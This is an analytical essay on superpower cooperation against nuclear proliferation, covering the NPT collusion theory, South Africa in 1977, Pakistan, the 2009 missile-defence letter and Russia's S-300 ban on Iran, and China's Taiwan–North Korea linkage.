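Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman set out a general theory of this arrangement in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). Scholars had mostly described the NPT either as a cartel, in which the superpowers imposed unequal rules on everyone else, or as a grand bargain, in which states without the bomb agreed not to build it in exchange for civilian nuclear help and a promise of eventual disarmament. Coe and Vaynman use a game-theoretic model to argue that neither account works without the other.

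They argue that, into the 1960s, each superpower saw advantages in letting selected clients have the bomb, since a nuclear ally could be a stronger one. Then France and China acquired nuclear weapons, became more defiant, and disrupted the two alliances. Washington and Moscow came to see an ally's bomb as a loss of control, and both became willing to make sacrifices to stop other allies from getting one.

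Most other governments preferred a world with few nuclear states to one with many, and would forgo nuclear weapons as long as they expected their neighbours to do the same. A few wanted the bomb regardless. If one of them got it, its neighbours would no longer have a reason to hold back, so someone had to coerce those few.

Neither superpower would restrain its clients alone. Coercion took resources, and a superpower that restrained its own clients while its rival armed others would be worse off than if neither had held back. A client under pressure could also turn to the other superpower for help. Each therefore did its share on condition that the other did too, and neither protected states the other was pressing. Coe and Vaynman call this collusion rather than cooperation because the two governments agreed privately, sometimes disguised their agreement, and acted against the interests of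 particular states.

Some invented figures show why it matters that most states forgo nuclear weapons willingly. Suppose each superpower gains 12 from a world without new nuclear states and loses 4 for each holdout it coerces alone. One superpower could coerce up to three holdouts without a net loss, and two sharing the burden equally could coerce six. With twenty holdouts, each would lose 40 to gain 12, and both would give up. Civilian nuclear help and the promise of disarmament keep the number of holdouts down, while coercing the holdouts assures other states that they can safely forgo nuclear weapons. Some recent proposals for a cartel of leading AI states follow a similar logic.

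To test the theory, Coe and Vaynman compiled a dataset of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or comply with it. The reactions fitted the theory's predictions, and archival documents showed the two governments colluding to negotiate and enforce the treaty. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the treaty and its enforcement have substantially reduced proliferation, though earlier studies had found little effect. This conclusion rests more on the model than on the data. The dataset can show that the superpowers reacted as predicted, but the number of states that would have sought the bomb without a treaty has to come from the model.

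Nuti doubts the theory's account of why collusion began. He thinks the main cause was Soviet strategic parity, which left both superpowers open to destruction and forced them to stabilise Europe. He considers French and Chinese defiance secondary and thinks Moscow's main worry was always Germany. The 1963 record supports him on Soviet motives, since Khrushchev played down the Chinese bomb while his ambassador kept raising the MLF. Nuti also objects that the model divides states into nuclear and non-nuclear, which leaves out the many that stopped in between, and that it does not easily explain why a superpower pressed a state in one decade and ignored it in another.

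Elisabeth Roehrlich, also writing in the forum, asks how the theory accounts for earlier cooperation, such as the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in the 1950s and the 1963 test ban. In those years, by Coe and Vaynman's account, each superpower still saw gains in arming its clients. Eliza Gheorghe, a political scientist at Bilkent University, starts instead from the observation that suppliers of nuclear technology compete for sales, which makes the bomb easier to get. That fits the exporters' meetings, where the resistance to strict controls came from commercial rivals within the American alliance.

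### South Africa, August 1977

In August 1977 the superpowers reversed their positions of 1963, and Moscow asked Washington to act as intermediary in stopping South Africa's nuclear programme. The Soviet Union had no relations with South Africa, while the United States and France were its main nuclear suppliers. According to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023), the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that the Soviet Union had found a nuclear test site in South Africa, and asked the United States and others for "energetic efforts" to prevent a new nuclear state. The site was at Vastrap in the Kalahari desert, where engineers had drilled two shafts 750 feet deep. The History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR* describes a similar letter to the British prime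 minister, James Callaghan, dated 8 August.

The message caught Washington unprepared. On 8 August Christopher (1977), the acting secretary of state, told Carter that the government had no evidence of a test site in the Kalahari or anywhere else in South Africa, although an American satellite had photographed the site on 4 July. Bidgood and Potter could not establish when analysts first studied the pictures. On 14 August Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, wrote to the French foreign minister that American intelligence confirmed a facility with many features of an underground test site (State Department, *South African Nuclear Test Issue*, 1977). Carter told Brezhnev the same the next day.

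Farley (1977), in *The South African Nuclear Test Issue*, laid out the State Department's plan. The United States would ask to inspect the suspected test site immediately and give Pretoria only a few days to answer. Farley hoped France would join the request because it was the dominant supplier to South Africa's nuclear power programme. If Pretoria refused, Washington would end all nuclear cooperation. Farley was willing to let Pretoria dismantle the site without admitting what it was for, if it also promised not to test, opened all its nuclear plants to inspection and joined the NPT.

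Pretoria stalled. On 19 August, Richardson (1977) reported in *South African Nuclear Problem*, a memorandum for the National Security Council staff, that the CIA saw a negligible chance of the site being anything but a test facility. He proposed raising the pressure in stages, up to a public statement that Washington would not discourage action against South Africa in the UN Security Council. Washington needed an answer quickly because an international conference against apartheid was about to open in Lagos.

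Within days the South African government gave assurances that it had no nuclear explosive and did not intend to develop one, that the Kalahari site was not for nuclear tests, and that the government would not carry out a test. Carter announced these assurances on 23 August. No American inspected the site, and no test took place.

A president's threat to cut off nuclear fuel was easy to believe because Congress was inclined to do so anyway. Rabinowitz recounts in *Interview with former South African Foreign Minister R.F. "Pik" Botha* that pressure from Congress had already stopped American fuel shipments to a South African research reactor in 1975, and a year later led Pretoria to withdraw its bid for two American power reactors. South Africa was spending heavily on the French-built replacements at Koeberg, which would be useless without enriched fuel.

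Brezhnev offered no concession for any of this, although Moscow could have made the affair much more painful. The Soviet press accused the West of abetting a South African bomb, but the American ambassador James Leonard called Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko's remarks at the UN "careful and moderate". According to NZPA's *S.A. action eases East-West strain*, White House officials told the *New York Times* that Brezhnev's private approach had helped to ease relations. Carter potentially had more to lose, because he needed South Africa's help in negotiating majority rule in Rhodesia and independence for Namibia, but he pressed Pretoria anyway. Although the superpowers were backing opposite sides in the Horn of Africa at the time, they cooperated over the Kalahari because both feared a South African nuclear test, and neither had to offer the other anything in return.

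### Stopping a test without stopping the programme

Officials in Washington knew they had obtained little. On 22 August, the day before Carter's announcement, Nye, Harrop and Kreisberg forwarded a memorandum for the president warning that South Africa remained "poised on the weapons threshold" (*South African Nuclear Issue*, 1977). Its enrichment plant at Valindaba could produce bomb material and was closed to inspectors. Even if South Africa had joined the NPT, inspections would not have covered the Kalahari site, because they applied to declared nuclear material and the site had none. Inspections would also normally begin only after eighteen months, long enough to stockpile uranium. The officials feared other governments would conclude that they could build test sites, and even bombs, as long as they did not explode one.

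The same day, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, sent him an intelligence assessment that reached a similar view (Brzezinski, 1977, *Information Items*). According to the assessment, South Africa planned to go through every stage of a weapons programme, including an eventual test, but nothing was forcing its leaders to hurry, so pressure might delay a test. Brzezinski rejected a demand to dismantle the site as "too much to ask", and Carter wrote on one memorandum that if the South Africans had to lie about their plans, "Let them save face". *Turns Out We Came Closer Than We Knew* (Pierce, 2023) quotes both remarks from the released documents.

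In September 1977 Washington tried to stop the weapons programme itself. Under the terms in Brzezinski's memorandum *South Africa* (1977), the United States would supply fuel for the Koeberg reactors if South Africa committed to the NPT and opened Valindaba to inspection. South Africa declined, and Carter banned the fuel exports near the end of his term. South Africa built six bombs and had begun a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk halted the programme, which he disclosed in 1993.

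Similar inducements and threats had prevented a test in August but failed to stop the programme afterwards, and American resolve had little to do with the difference. Satellites can see a test site, and an explosion is a single event that the whole world can detect. Enrichment goes on inside a building for years, and American intelligence never properly penetrated the weapons programme, as the History News Network's *Apartheid Regime's Nuclear Weapons Program Eluded Outside Investigators* recounts. Pretoria also had less to lose by giving up the test. It kept the bomb, since engineers could rely on South Africa's simple uranium design without a full test, whereas opening Valindaba would have meant giving up the weapon.

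South Africa later sought reactor fuel in return for the same restraint. In May 1981 its foreign minister, Pik Botha, told President Reagan that South Africa would never explode a device without first informing Washington, and asked him to stop obstructing French fuel for Koeberg. The fuel arrived, and the first reactor started in July 1984. Botha was sure his promise had secured the fuel, and he recalled citing it to block a proposed test in about 1988. Rabinowitz found South African notes that confirm much of the conversation, but Secretary of State Alexander Haig's summary does not mention the promise, and Reagan may have meant to release the fuel anyway. The episode still shows the danger of rewarding a visible step, because a government that learns its rivals will make concessions to prevent a test has a reason to keep the possibility of one open. Botha explained that South Africa's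 test preparations were meant to be noticed by foreign intelligence services.

Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller defend such deals as part of nonproliferation policy. They argue that a hidden arsenal does less harm than a declared one, because an open test can push neighbours to build their own bombs and make the treaty look worthless. This is a fair defence of the 1977 outcome, as long as that outcome isn't counted as having restrained the programme.

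### How Afghanistan protected Pakistan's programme

Israel was the model for these quiet arrangements. *Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr 2006) describes how, when President Nixon took office in 1969, there was evidence that Israel would soon have the bomb, and it was still unclear whether enough states would ratify the NPT. Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, reached an understanding that Israel would neither test nor declare its weapons, and American pressure subsided. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in the forum, suspects that Washington would have gone further if Israel had mattered less to it strategically, for instance by making sales of F-4 fighters conditional on Israel signing the treaty.

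Pakistan's case is clearer because American policy changed twice within eleven years. In an August 1977 memorandum, Christopher told Carter of a French plan to redesign a plant France had agreed to build in Pakistan, so that it could not produce plutonium. Pakistan was also building a uranium enrichment plant, and in April 1979 the United States cut off most of its aid because of it. In December the Soviet army invaded Afghanistan. Pakistan became the route for American weapons to the Afghan resistance, and American priorities changed almost at once. Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said that the United States still objected to the nuclear programme but "we will now set that aside for the time being".

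The Reagan administration agreed a six-year, 3.2 billion dollar aid package with Pakistan in 1981, and Congress waived the law that had stopped aid in 1979. In return, Washington asked for much the same as it had asked of Israel, above all that Pakistan not test a nuclear device. In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler amendment, which allowed aid to continue only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and Bush certified this every year until October 1990, when Bush declined and the aid stopped, twenty months after the last Soviet troops had left Afghanistan.

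In the linkages described so far, a government used another issue to gain leverage over a nuclear programme. Here Pakistan, the target, controlled the other issue. Washington could threaten to cut off aid, but doing so would have endangered its own campaign in Afghanistan, and Pakistan's leaders could see that. The Pressler amendment might have made the threat believable by taking the decision away from the president. However, it left him to judge whether Pakistan had a bomb, and he had strong reasons to judge that it did not. Once the war no longer depended on Pakistan, Washington could cut off aid with little harm to its own interests, but by then Pakistan could make a weapon, and it tested several in 1998.

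Moscow had good reason to want Pakistan's nuclear programme stopped but little means of stopping it, because its own invasion of Afghanistan had given Pakistan protection. According to Szalontai's research, Moscow was willing to tolerate an Indian attack on Pakistan's nuclear plants. The superpowers continued their regular talks on proliferation, meeting every six months for much of the Carter and Reagan years, so their general bargain survived with Pakistan as an exception. China was not part of that bargain either. It had not joined the NPT and had no obligations to the superpowers. According to the Wilson Center, the CIA obtained intelligence, which it later confirmed, that China had given Pakistan weapons design information.

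Rabinowitz and Miller argue that American opposition to the Pakistani programme never fully receded. Brands thinks this may overstate the case, and the timing of the 1990 aid cut-off supports his view, since the certificates had continued for years while evidence about the programme mounted.

Soviet policy towards India followed a similar pattern. In 1967–68 Moscow resented Indian criticism of the NPT, which might have encouraged West Germany to resist the treaty. But Moscow did not criticise India's test in May 1974. Szalontai argues that this was because West Germany had by then signed and ratified the treaty, and because a nuclear India would help to balance China. West Germany did not in fact complete ratification for another year, but the outcome there was no longer much in doubt. Nuti concludes that both superpowers pursued nonproliferation only when nothing more urgent was at stake.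 This is too sweeping for South Africa, where Carter put other African goals at risk for the sake of nonproliferation, but it fits Pakistan and India well.

### Superpower cooperation in 2026

By January 2026 very little of this cooperation remained. In the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, Petrovics (2026) describes Russia and China as spoilers of sanctions they once supported. Russia helped negotiate the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and backed UN sanctions on North Korea. Its support faltered after the United States left the Iran deal in 2018, and largely collapsed after it invaded Ukraine in 2022 and came to rely on Iranian and North Korean arms. China has signed a 25-year cooperation plan with Iran and, since 2018, has called for easing sanctions on North Korea. Russia, and to a lesser extent China, blocked agreement at the NPT's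 2022 review conference.

Washington has contributed to the breakdown. Petrovics records the argument that its exit from the Iran deal, its 2019 withdrawal from a treaty on intermediate-range missiles and its air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 weakened the other powers' trust. It also has less to offer or withhold than it did in the Cold War. *The End of Inhibition* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) cites a count in which American companies supplied four of the 33 foreign-built power reactors begun since 2000, and Chinese and Russian companies supplied nineteen. In 2014 the United States wanted Vietnam to give up uranium enrichment as a condition of nuclear cooperation, but had to settle for a non-binding statement because Japan and Russia were willing to sell reactors with fewer conditions. Sanctions also hurt Iran less while China buys its oil.

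In 2017 Macdonald asked whether a rising China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union had. Coe and Vaynman's model covers two superpowers. A third makes the bargain harder, because any two that enforce it must worry that the third will help the target. Petrovics thinks the United States, Russia and China all still have a selfish interest in reviving the bargain, since Russia and China could otherwise be surrounded by American allies with their own bombs. The same fear about West Germany led Moscow to negotiate in the 1960s. But unlike Russia today, the Soviet Union was not then relying on a government that wanted the bomb to help it fight a war.

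McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, judged the near-term prospects for nuclear cooperation with Russia or China "very dim" but saw no reason to assume they would stay that way. If the Pakistani case is a guide, Russia may become more willing to press North Korea once it no longer needs North Korean arms for Ukraine. North Korea will still have the technology Russia has shared in the meantime, including help with its space programme.

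## Missile defence and Russia's help against Iran, 2009–2015

In 1963 the United States did not offer Khrushchev the concession he most wanted, an end to the proposed NATO nuclear fleet. It came closer to naming such a trade in February 2009, when President Obama wrote to the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev. Obama suggested that the missile-defence system the United States planned to build in Poland and the Czech Republic would be unnecessary if Iran stopped working on nuclear warheads and ballistic missiles. The United States was the asking state, Russia the intermediary and Iran the target. Russian leaders saw the planned system as a danger to their own nuclear forces, so it put pressure on them whether or not the United States intended it to.

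### Why ten interceptors worried Moscow

President George W. Bush had planned to put ten interceptor missiles in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic. His officials said the sites would protect the United States and its allies from Iranian missiles. According to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Says No U.S. Quid Pro Quo*, senior Russian officials believed the plan was meant to weaken Russia's ability to strike back after a nuclear attack.

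A nuclear deterrent depends on that ability. Russia had well over a thousand long-range warheads, and if it launched them all, ten interceptors would have made no difference. The interceptors could matter more after an American first strike. To use invented figures, if such a strike left Russia with 30 warheads it could still launch, ten interceptors that never missed would stop a third of them, and thirty would stop them all. Leaders who expected to escape retaliation might take greater risks in a crisis, and advanced AI could raise the same worry.

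Moscow was therefore probably less worried about the first ten interceptors than about what might follow them. Russia later asked for a legal guarantee, with technical criteria, that the defences would not threaten its forces. The Obama administration refused to accept limits on the number or capabilities of its interceptors, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Bush had never taken up a Russian proposal to put part of the system on Russian soil and run it jointly. On 5 November 2008, the day after Americans elected Obama, Medvedev threatened to station missiles near Poland if the plan went ahead.

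### What Russia could do about Iran

Russia could veto sanctions in the UN Security Council, was building Iran's first nuclear power station at Bushehr, and sold Iran weapons. The most contentious sale was the S-300, a long-range air defence system. Iran already had a Russian system called the Tor-M1, but it could only hit targets up to 12 kilometres away and 6 kilometres high, so bombers could fly above it. According to Parker's *Russia and the Iranian Nuclear Program* (2012), the Russian press credited the S-300 with a range of 150 kilometres and a ceiling of 27 kilometres. With both systems, Iran could have made an American or Israeli attack on its nuclear plants much riskier. Iran's defence minister announced the S-300 contract, worth about 800 million dollars, in December 2007.

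Moscow had reasons of its own to restrain Iran. It feared nuclear weapons near its borders, and it would supply fuel for the Bushehr reactor only if Iran returned the spent fuel, which contains plutonium. It also voted for three rounds of UN sanctions between 2006 and March 2008. *Why Russia Supported Sanctions Against Iran* (Pikayev, 2010) describes how Bush tried to strengthen this cooperation by explicitly making an agreement on civilian nuclear trade depend on Russian help over Iran. In May 2008 Vladimir Putin signed a decree carrying out the latest sanctions, and a few days later Bush sent the agreement to Congress. After Russia went to war with Georgia in August, Bush withdrew the agreement. Moscow began blocking new sanctions, partly to punish Washington for its reaction to the war, even though Iran's nuclear programme was no less worrying than before.

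### The letter and the denials

Under Secretary of State William Burns hand-delivered Obama's letter to Moscow in February 2009. *In Secret Letter Last Month, Obama Offered Deal To Russia* (2009), a New York Times report reprinted in The Tech, describes the letter using accounts from unnamed American officials. The letter answered one from Medvedev and also discussed a successor to an expiring arms treaty and supply routes to Afghanistan. The officials said that it offered no direct quid pro quo but was meant to give Moscow a reason to join a common front against Iran. The Daily Beast's *Obama's Secret Russia Letter* repeats one official's remark: "It's almost saying to them, put up or shut up."

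Both presidents denied there was a trade. In the White House's *President Obama and British Prime Minister Brown Speak to Press* (2009), Obama says he had merely stated a fact, that because the system was aimed at Iran, a weaker Iranian commitment to nuclear weapons would reduce the need for it. Medvedev said that nobody set conditions of this kind, "especially on the Iranian problem", and his spokeswoman said that the letter contained no mutually binding proposals.

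The denials are correct in a narrow sense. The letter tied the sites to Iran's conduct and not to Russia's, so Moscow could have pressed Iran as hard as Washington wished and received nothing if Iran refused. But the letter was still an inducement, because Russia opposed the sites and could help remove the threat on which they depended. Both leaders also had good reasons to avoid the word "trade". Obama did not want the Polish and Czech governments, which had agreed to host the sites, to think he was trading away their security to Moscow. Medvedev could not easily admit to making a deal against Iran, a neighbour.

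### Cancelling the sites

Obama visited Moscow in July and indicated that he had ordered a 60-day review of the plan, according to Common Dreams (2009). After the visit, Medvedev again threatened to aim short-range Iskander missiles at Poland and the Czech Republic (Kramer, *Resetting U.S.-Russian Relations*).

On 17 September 2009 Obama cancelled the sites, although Iran had met none of the conditions in his letter. The White House's *President Obama Speaks on Missile Defense in Europe* (2009) attributes the decision to new intelligence that put more weight on Iran's short- and medium-range missiles, and to improvements in land- and sea-based interceptors. A "phased, adaptive" system using these interceptors would replace the old plan, and Obama reserved the right to improve the new system later. He called Russia's concerns about the old plan "entirely unfounded", which made it difficult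 to present the cancellation as a concession to Russia.

These reasons may well have been genuine. The defence secretary, Robert Gates, who had also served under Bush, recommended the change together with the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In a passage of his memoirs quoted by War on the Rocks, Gates wrote that political opposition in Poland and the Czech Republic was already holding up the old plan in 2008. Both governments still expressed extreme disappointment when Obama dropped it.

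If Washington wanted a different system anyway, it lost little by giving up the old one, and conceding first was less risky. On the illustrative figures used earlier, reducing the loss from 3 to 1 lowers the chance of reciprocation needed to break even from three in seven to one in seven. But a smaller sacrifice also creates less obligation to reciprocate. Russian officials could reasonably conclude that the Americans had changed their plans to suit themselves and that Russia owed them nothing.

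### Resolution 1929 and the S-300 ban

Later in September, Obama revealed that Iran had built a secret enrichment plant near Qom. His adviser Ben Rhodes explains in the Miller Center's *Ben Rhodes Oral History, interview 3* that the White House timed the disclosure to follow a Security Council session on nuclear weapons, which Obama chaired, to build pressure on Iran. The administration also backed a proposal concerning a research reactor in Tehran, partly as a test that would give Washington a case for harsher sanctions if Iran failed to follow through. Iran rejected Russian offers to supply enriched fuel for the reactor.

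In the spring of 2010 Washington made other gestures towards Moscow. Obama and Medvedev signed the New START treaty, which cut the ceiling on deployed long-range warheads by about 30 per cent. In May Obama sent the civilian nuclear agreement back to Congress, and he lifted sanctions on several Russian companies and universities accused of helping Iran.

On 9 June 2010 Russia and the other four permanent members of the Security Council voted for Resolution 1929, which imposed the toughest sanctions on Iran up to that time. Moscow made sure the resolution did not authorise force and allowed Russia's nuclear and space cooperation with Iran to continue. The embargo on major weapons omitted air defence systems, reportedly at Russian insistence. Russian officials then contradicted one another about whether the resolution covered the S-300. Pikayev, writing within days of the vote, thought Moscow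 wanted to keep the S-300 contract as a bargaining chip with both Washington and Tehran.

Medvedev settled the matter on 22 September with a decree that banned the transfer of S-300s by name (the Atlantic Council reproduces the wording). Moscow returned Iran's down payment of $166.8 million, and Iran later brought a claim for $4 billion. The White House praised Medvedev's "leadership" (RFE/RL, *U.S. Welcomes Russian Ban On Arms To Iran*, 2010). Iran's defence minister said the Russians had broken a contract and could not be trusted (RIA Novosti, *Tehran condemns Moscow over S-300 delivery ban*, 2010).

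### Was it an exchange?

The S-300 ban is better evidence of an exchange than the vote. Russia had supported sanctions before, and in June 2010 it was returning to a policy it had abandoned after the war in Georgia. The ban went further than the resolution required and lost Russia money and goodwill in Tehran. In April 2015, Obama said that Russia had "paused or suspended the sale at our request" around the time he first met Putin, and that sanctions had not forbidden the sale (Iran Watch, *President Obama's Remarks on Nuclear Talks in Joint Press Conference*). The Washington Institute's *Russian S-300 Missiles to Iran* judges that the cancellation of the missile-defence sites "likely facilitated" Russia's decision.

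The order of events weakens this case. Obama first met Putin in July 2009, two months before cancelling the sites, so the cancellation cannot explain the pause. Parker finds signs that Moscow was reconsidering even earlier. Iran's defence minister claimed that Russia should have delivered the missiles in the summer of 2008, and hints that Moscow might hold them back appeared before Obama took office. A Russian who claimed to have taken part in the negotiations blamed the delay on Iranian haggling over the price. At most, the cancellation helped turn a delay into a formal ban.

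Israel also wanted the sale stopped and offered Russia its own incentives. It ended military cooperation with Georgia in August 2008, sold Russia advanced drones in April 2009, and signed a military cooperation agreement with Russia in September 2010, the month of the ban. The Washington Institute lists all three as likely influences on Russia's decision. They were also more closely connected to Russian arms sales than radars in the Czech Republic were.

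Iran itself did much to drive Russia away. It hid the Qom plant, refused Russian compromises on enrichment, and in 2009 briefly closed its airspace to a Russian fighter on its way to an arms exhibition. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad attacked Medvedev personally in May 2010. By then Moscow had less to lose in Iran. Trade between the two countries barely exceeded 3 billion dollars in 2009, about a tenth of Russia's trade with Turkey the year before. Bushehr was also no longer vital to the Russian nuclear industry, which had reactor contracts in China, India and elsewhere.

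The other rival explanation is the "reset", Obama's policy of seeking agreements with Russia where interests overlapped. Michael McFaul, the adviser who did most to design it, lists its aims in FRONTLINE's *Michael McFaul* (2017) as New START, sanctions on Iran, a supply route to Afghanistan, and Russian entry into the World Trade Organization. Any of these could have given Moscow a reason to help. In the Monterey Initiative in Russian Studies' *The Ambassadorial Series* (2021), McFaul says that the administration refused to trade away its interests or its relationships with other countries, but also that Resolution 1929 would have been impossible without engaging Russia. McFaul has a stake in this account. Pikayev, who had no such stake, mentions the nuclear agreement and the lifted sanctions in his explanation of the vote, but not the missile-defence sites.

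The cancellation probably contributed to the vote and the ban only indirectly. It removed one of Moscow's main grievances, which allowed relations to improve and so gave Medvedev more to lose by shielding Iran. Russian cooperation over Iran had collapsed in 2008 as soon as relations with Washington did, which supports this reading. Such a loose exchange would have left much the same record as no exchange at all, so the case is weak evidence that a specific concession can secure a specific act of restraint.

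### How long Moscow held back

Russia's active help ended quickly. By Parker's account, Russia began opposing another round of UN sanctions in February 2011, eight months after Resolution 1929 and well before the reset collapsed. McFaul dates that collapse to September 2011, when Putin announced that he would return to the presidency. Large protests followed that winter, and Putin blamed the United States for them.

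The missile-defence dispute had also revived. Medvedev warned that the fourth phase of the replacement system, which would have put faster interceptors in Poland, could start a new arms race. Washington cancelled that phase in March 2013, according to the European Leadership Network. The 2009 cancellation of the original sites had given Moscow no lasting assurance, because the United States could still build something Moscow feared as much.

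The S-300 ban lasted much longer. Reports of a coming sale surfaced in 2013, when the two governments were at odds over Syria, and again during the conflict over Ukraine. But Putin did not lift the ban until 13 April 2015, more than a year after Russia annexed Crimea. RFE/RL notes that his decree came two weeks after Iran and six powers, including Russia, agreed on the framework of a nuclear deal. DW's *Moscow to deliver missiles to Iran* (2015) reported that Moscow was also carrying out an oil-for-goods swap with Iran worth about 20 billion dollars. Parker had predicted in 2012 that Russia would ease the pressure mainly if Iran cooperated more on its nuclear work, and the timing largely fits that prediction.

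Refusing a sale required less of Moscow than voting for new sanctions, because it only had to do nothing and could change its mind at any time. The threat to sell also gave it leverage, for example in discouraging the United States and Israel from arming Ukraine. The Washington Institute argues that a possible sale was more useful to Russia than a completed one.

Obama said he was surprised that the suspension had "held this long", and The Washington Times (2015) records that he attributed its end to worsening relations and the strain on Russia's economy. He did not accuse Putin of breaking a promise, and he had none to cite, because the two governments had never agreed on what Russia had to do or for how long.

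## Taiwan and China's pressure on North Korea, 1993–2026

American and Chinese officials have been more open about trading concessions on Taiwan for pressure on North Korea than Obama and Medvedev were about missile defence and Iran. In this case, the United States is the asking state, China is the intermediary and North Korea is the target. China has been North Korea's treaty ally since 1961, supplies most of its oil, accounts for most of its trade, and can veto UN Security Council sanctions. Beijing's main demands of Washington concern Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims as its territory and that buys most of its weapons from the United States.

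Shuxian Luo, who teaches Asian studies at the University of Hawai'i, argues in *A Plum for a Peach?* (Texas National Security Review, September 2026) that China's treatment of North Korea depends on American conduct on Taiwan. In Luo's account, China restrains North Korea when it feels assured about Taiwan, and otherwise tolerates or protects North Korea. Some earlier scholars thought that Beijing kept the two issues apart. Luo traces the pattern from 1993 to 2024 using Chinese official documents and journals, American memoirs and diplomatic cables, and interviews with former American and South Korean officials.

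### Assurance, cooperation and the conditions for a trade

Luo defines assurance on Taiwan as Washington opposing any unilateral change to the status quo by Beijing or Taipei, keeping its ties with Taiwan unofficial, and supporting a peaceful settlement that both sides can accept. This last part means that Washington does not seek the island's permanent separation from the mainland.

Luo sets three scope conditions for linking Taiwan to North Korea. The first two, which apply to any such bargain, are that the two sides have different priorities and offer concessions of similar weight. China cares more about Taiwan's legal status than about calm in the Taiwan Strait, and more about stability in Korea than about disarming North Korea, while the United States has the opposite priorities on both. After the attacks of September 2001, Beijing tried to tie its help against terrorism to Taiwan but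 soon gave up, probably because it had too little to offer. It would not even let American military supplies cross its territory into Afghanistan. On its second attempt, it found a concession of similar weight in North Korea, where Washington could do little without China. The third condition is that the two governments expect to keep dealing with each other. Neither dispute can end in a single swap, as the Cuban missile crisis did, so each side can punish the other later for breaking its word.

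Under these conditions, China can use each kind of linkage described earlier, which gives it four strategies. It bargains openly when its claim to Taiwan is seriously challenged but Washington is accommodating (explicit affirmative linkage). When the claim looks safe, it settles for American non-interference (implicit affirmative linkage). When Washington looks threatening, China retaliates by condoning North Korea's conduct or, if the threat seems fundamental, by shielding North Korea.

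To test this, Luo sorts events into high, medium and low levels of cooperation and assurance, using seven indicators.

| Indicator | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| **China's cooperation:** public statements | condemns North Korea | blames the United States |
| sanctions | supports and enforces them | blocks or vetoes them |
| visits | only officials below the top leadership | the top leader |
| multilateral talks | active support | obstruction |
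| **American assurance:** public statements | opposes Taiwanese independence | claims a duty to defend Taiwan |
| arms sales | two a year at most, no major weapons platforms | more than two a year, with major platforms |
| official contact | restricted stopovers by Taiwan's leaders, no high-level visits | prominent stopovers, frequent high-level visits |

### No exchange in 1993–94

In March 1993 North Korea threatened to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. China opposed a Security Council condemnation, and abstained in May when the Council urged North Korea to reconsider. China's relations with the United States had been poor since the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989. They improved after Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin met in Seattle in November 1993, and China then began to press North Korea in earnest. By December it had pushed North Korea into accepting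 international inspections. When North Korea obstructed the inspectors in spring 1994, China abstained on a resolution referring the case to the Security Council, a step it would earlier have resisted. In June a Hong Kong newspaper close to the Chinese government suggested that China might suspend oil and food supplies if the UN imposed sanctions.

Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, confirmed to Luo that China asked for nothing on Taiwan in return. Taiwan was causing little friction, and the Clinton administration tried to avoid creating any. When Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, passed through Hawaii in April 1994, Washington allowed him only a refuelling stop. The Taiwan specialist Richard Bush attributes this partly to the need to keep Beijing's position on North Korea close to Washington's. American officials were thus already adjusting their Taiwan policy to protect Chinese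 help.

The episode is mixed evidence for the linkage argument. Assurance and cooperation were both high, as Luo would predict. But China pressed North Korea without being rewarded for it, so it might also have applied some of its later pressure without a reward.

In May 1995 Washington gave Lee a visa to visit Cornell University, which set off a military crisis in the Taiwan Strait. Chinese leaders concluded that the United States was using Taiwan to hold China back. By 2000 Zhang Xizhen, a Peking University professor, had written that China's mediation over North Korea should depend on American policy towards Taiwan and missile defence.

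### An open exchange, 2002–08

The second crisis began in October 2002, when North Korea's secret uranium enrichment programme came to light. Beijing was already alarmed about Taiwan. President George W. Bush had promised to do "whatever it took" to defend the island and had approved its largest arms purchase since 1992. In August Taiwan's president, Chen Shui-bian, had declared that there was one country on each side of the strait. When Bush received Jiang at his Texas ranch that October, Jiang pledged to work for a nuclear-free Korea. He also urged Bush to say that the United States "opposed" Taiwanese independence, rather than that it "did not support" it. Bush agreed privately, but public American policy did not change.

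The bargaining grew more explicit after North Korea left the NPT. Secretary of State Colin Powell went to Beijing in February 2003 to ask China to host talks, and Chinese officials replied that their help would depend on "trade-offs". One told the Washington Post that the United States could not expect China to keep giving without getting something in return. In March China briefly halted oil supplies to North Korea. This was a severe measure because China supplied more than 88 per cent of North Korea's oil, according to the Heritage Foundation's *China's Korean Conundrum* (2002). Beijing also signalled that its promise to defend North Korea depended on North Korean behaviour. The Six-Party Talks, between the two Koreas, China, the United States, Japan and Russia, opened in August. That autumn, acting on American intelligence, China stopped a rail shipment of chemicals that North Korea could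 have used to extract plutonium.

Bush made his most visible concession on 9 December 2003. With the Chinese premier, Wen Jiabao, beside him, he criticised Chen for seeming willing to change the status quo unilaterally, "which we oppose", and praised China as a partner on North Korea. In 2004 Powell told Chinese-language television that the United States would not support independence movements, and his deputy, Richard Armitage, said Washington was not required to defend Taiwan.

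Bush also had good reason of his own to rebuke Chen, who was proposing referendums that touched on Taiwan's sovereignty and risked a war that the United States might have to join. Washington therefore gave up little by rebuking him, which made the trade with China easier.

Chinese officials usually denied trading help on North Korea for American support on Taiwan. The Taipei Times (2004) reported such denials alongside complaints from American officials that Taiwan was taking over the agenda and affecting Chinese cooperation on Korea. In 2005, however, a vice foreign minister, Zhou Wenzhong, called the issues separate but inherently linked, and said that one motive for China's growing help was to win American support on Taiwan. Statements like this are Luo's best evidence because they describe the exchange directly, while matching dates only suggest it. They are still bargaining statements,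 and an official seeking a concession has reason to exaggerate how much help it would bring.

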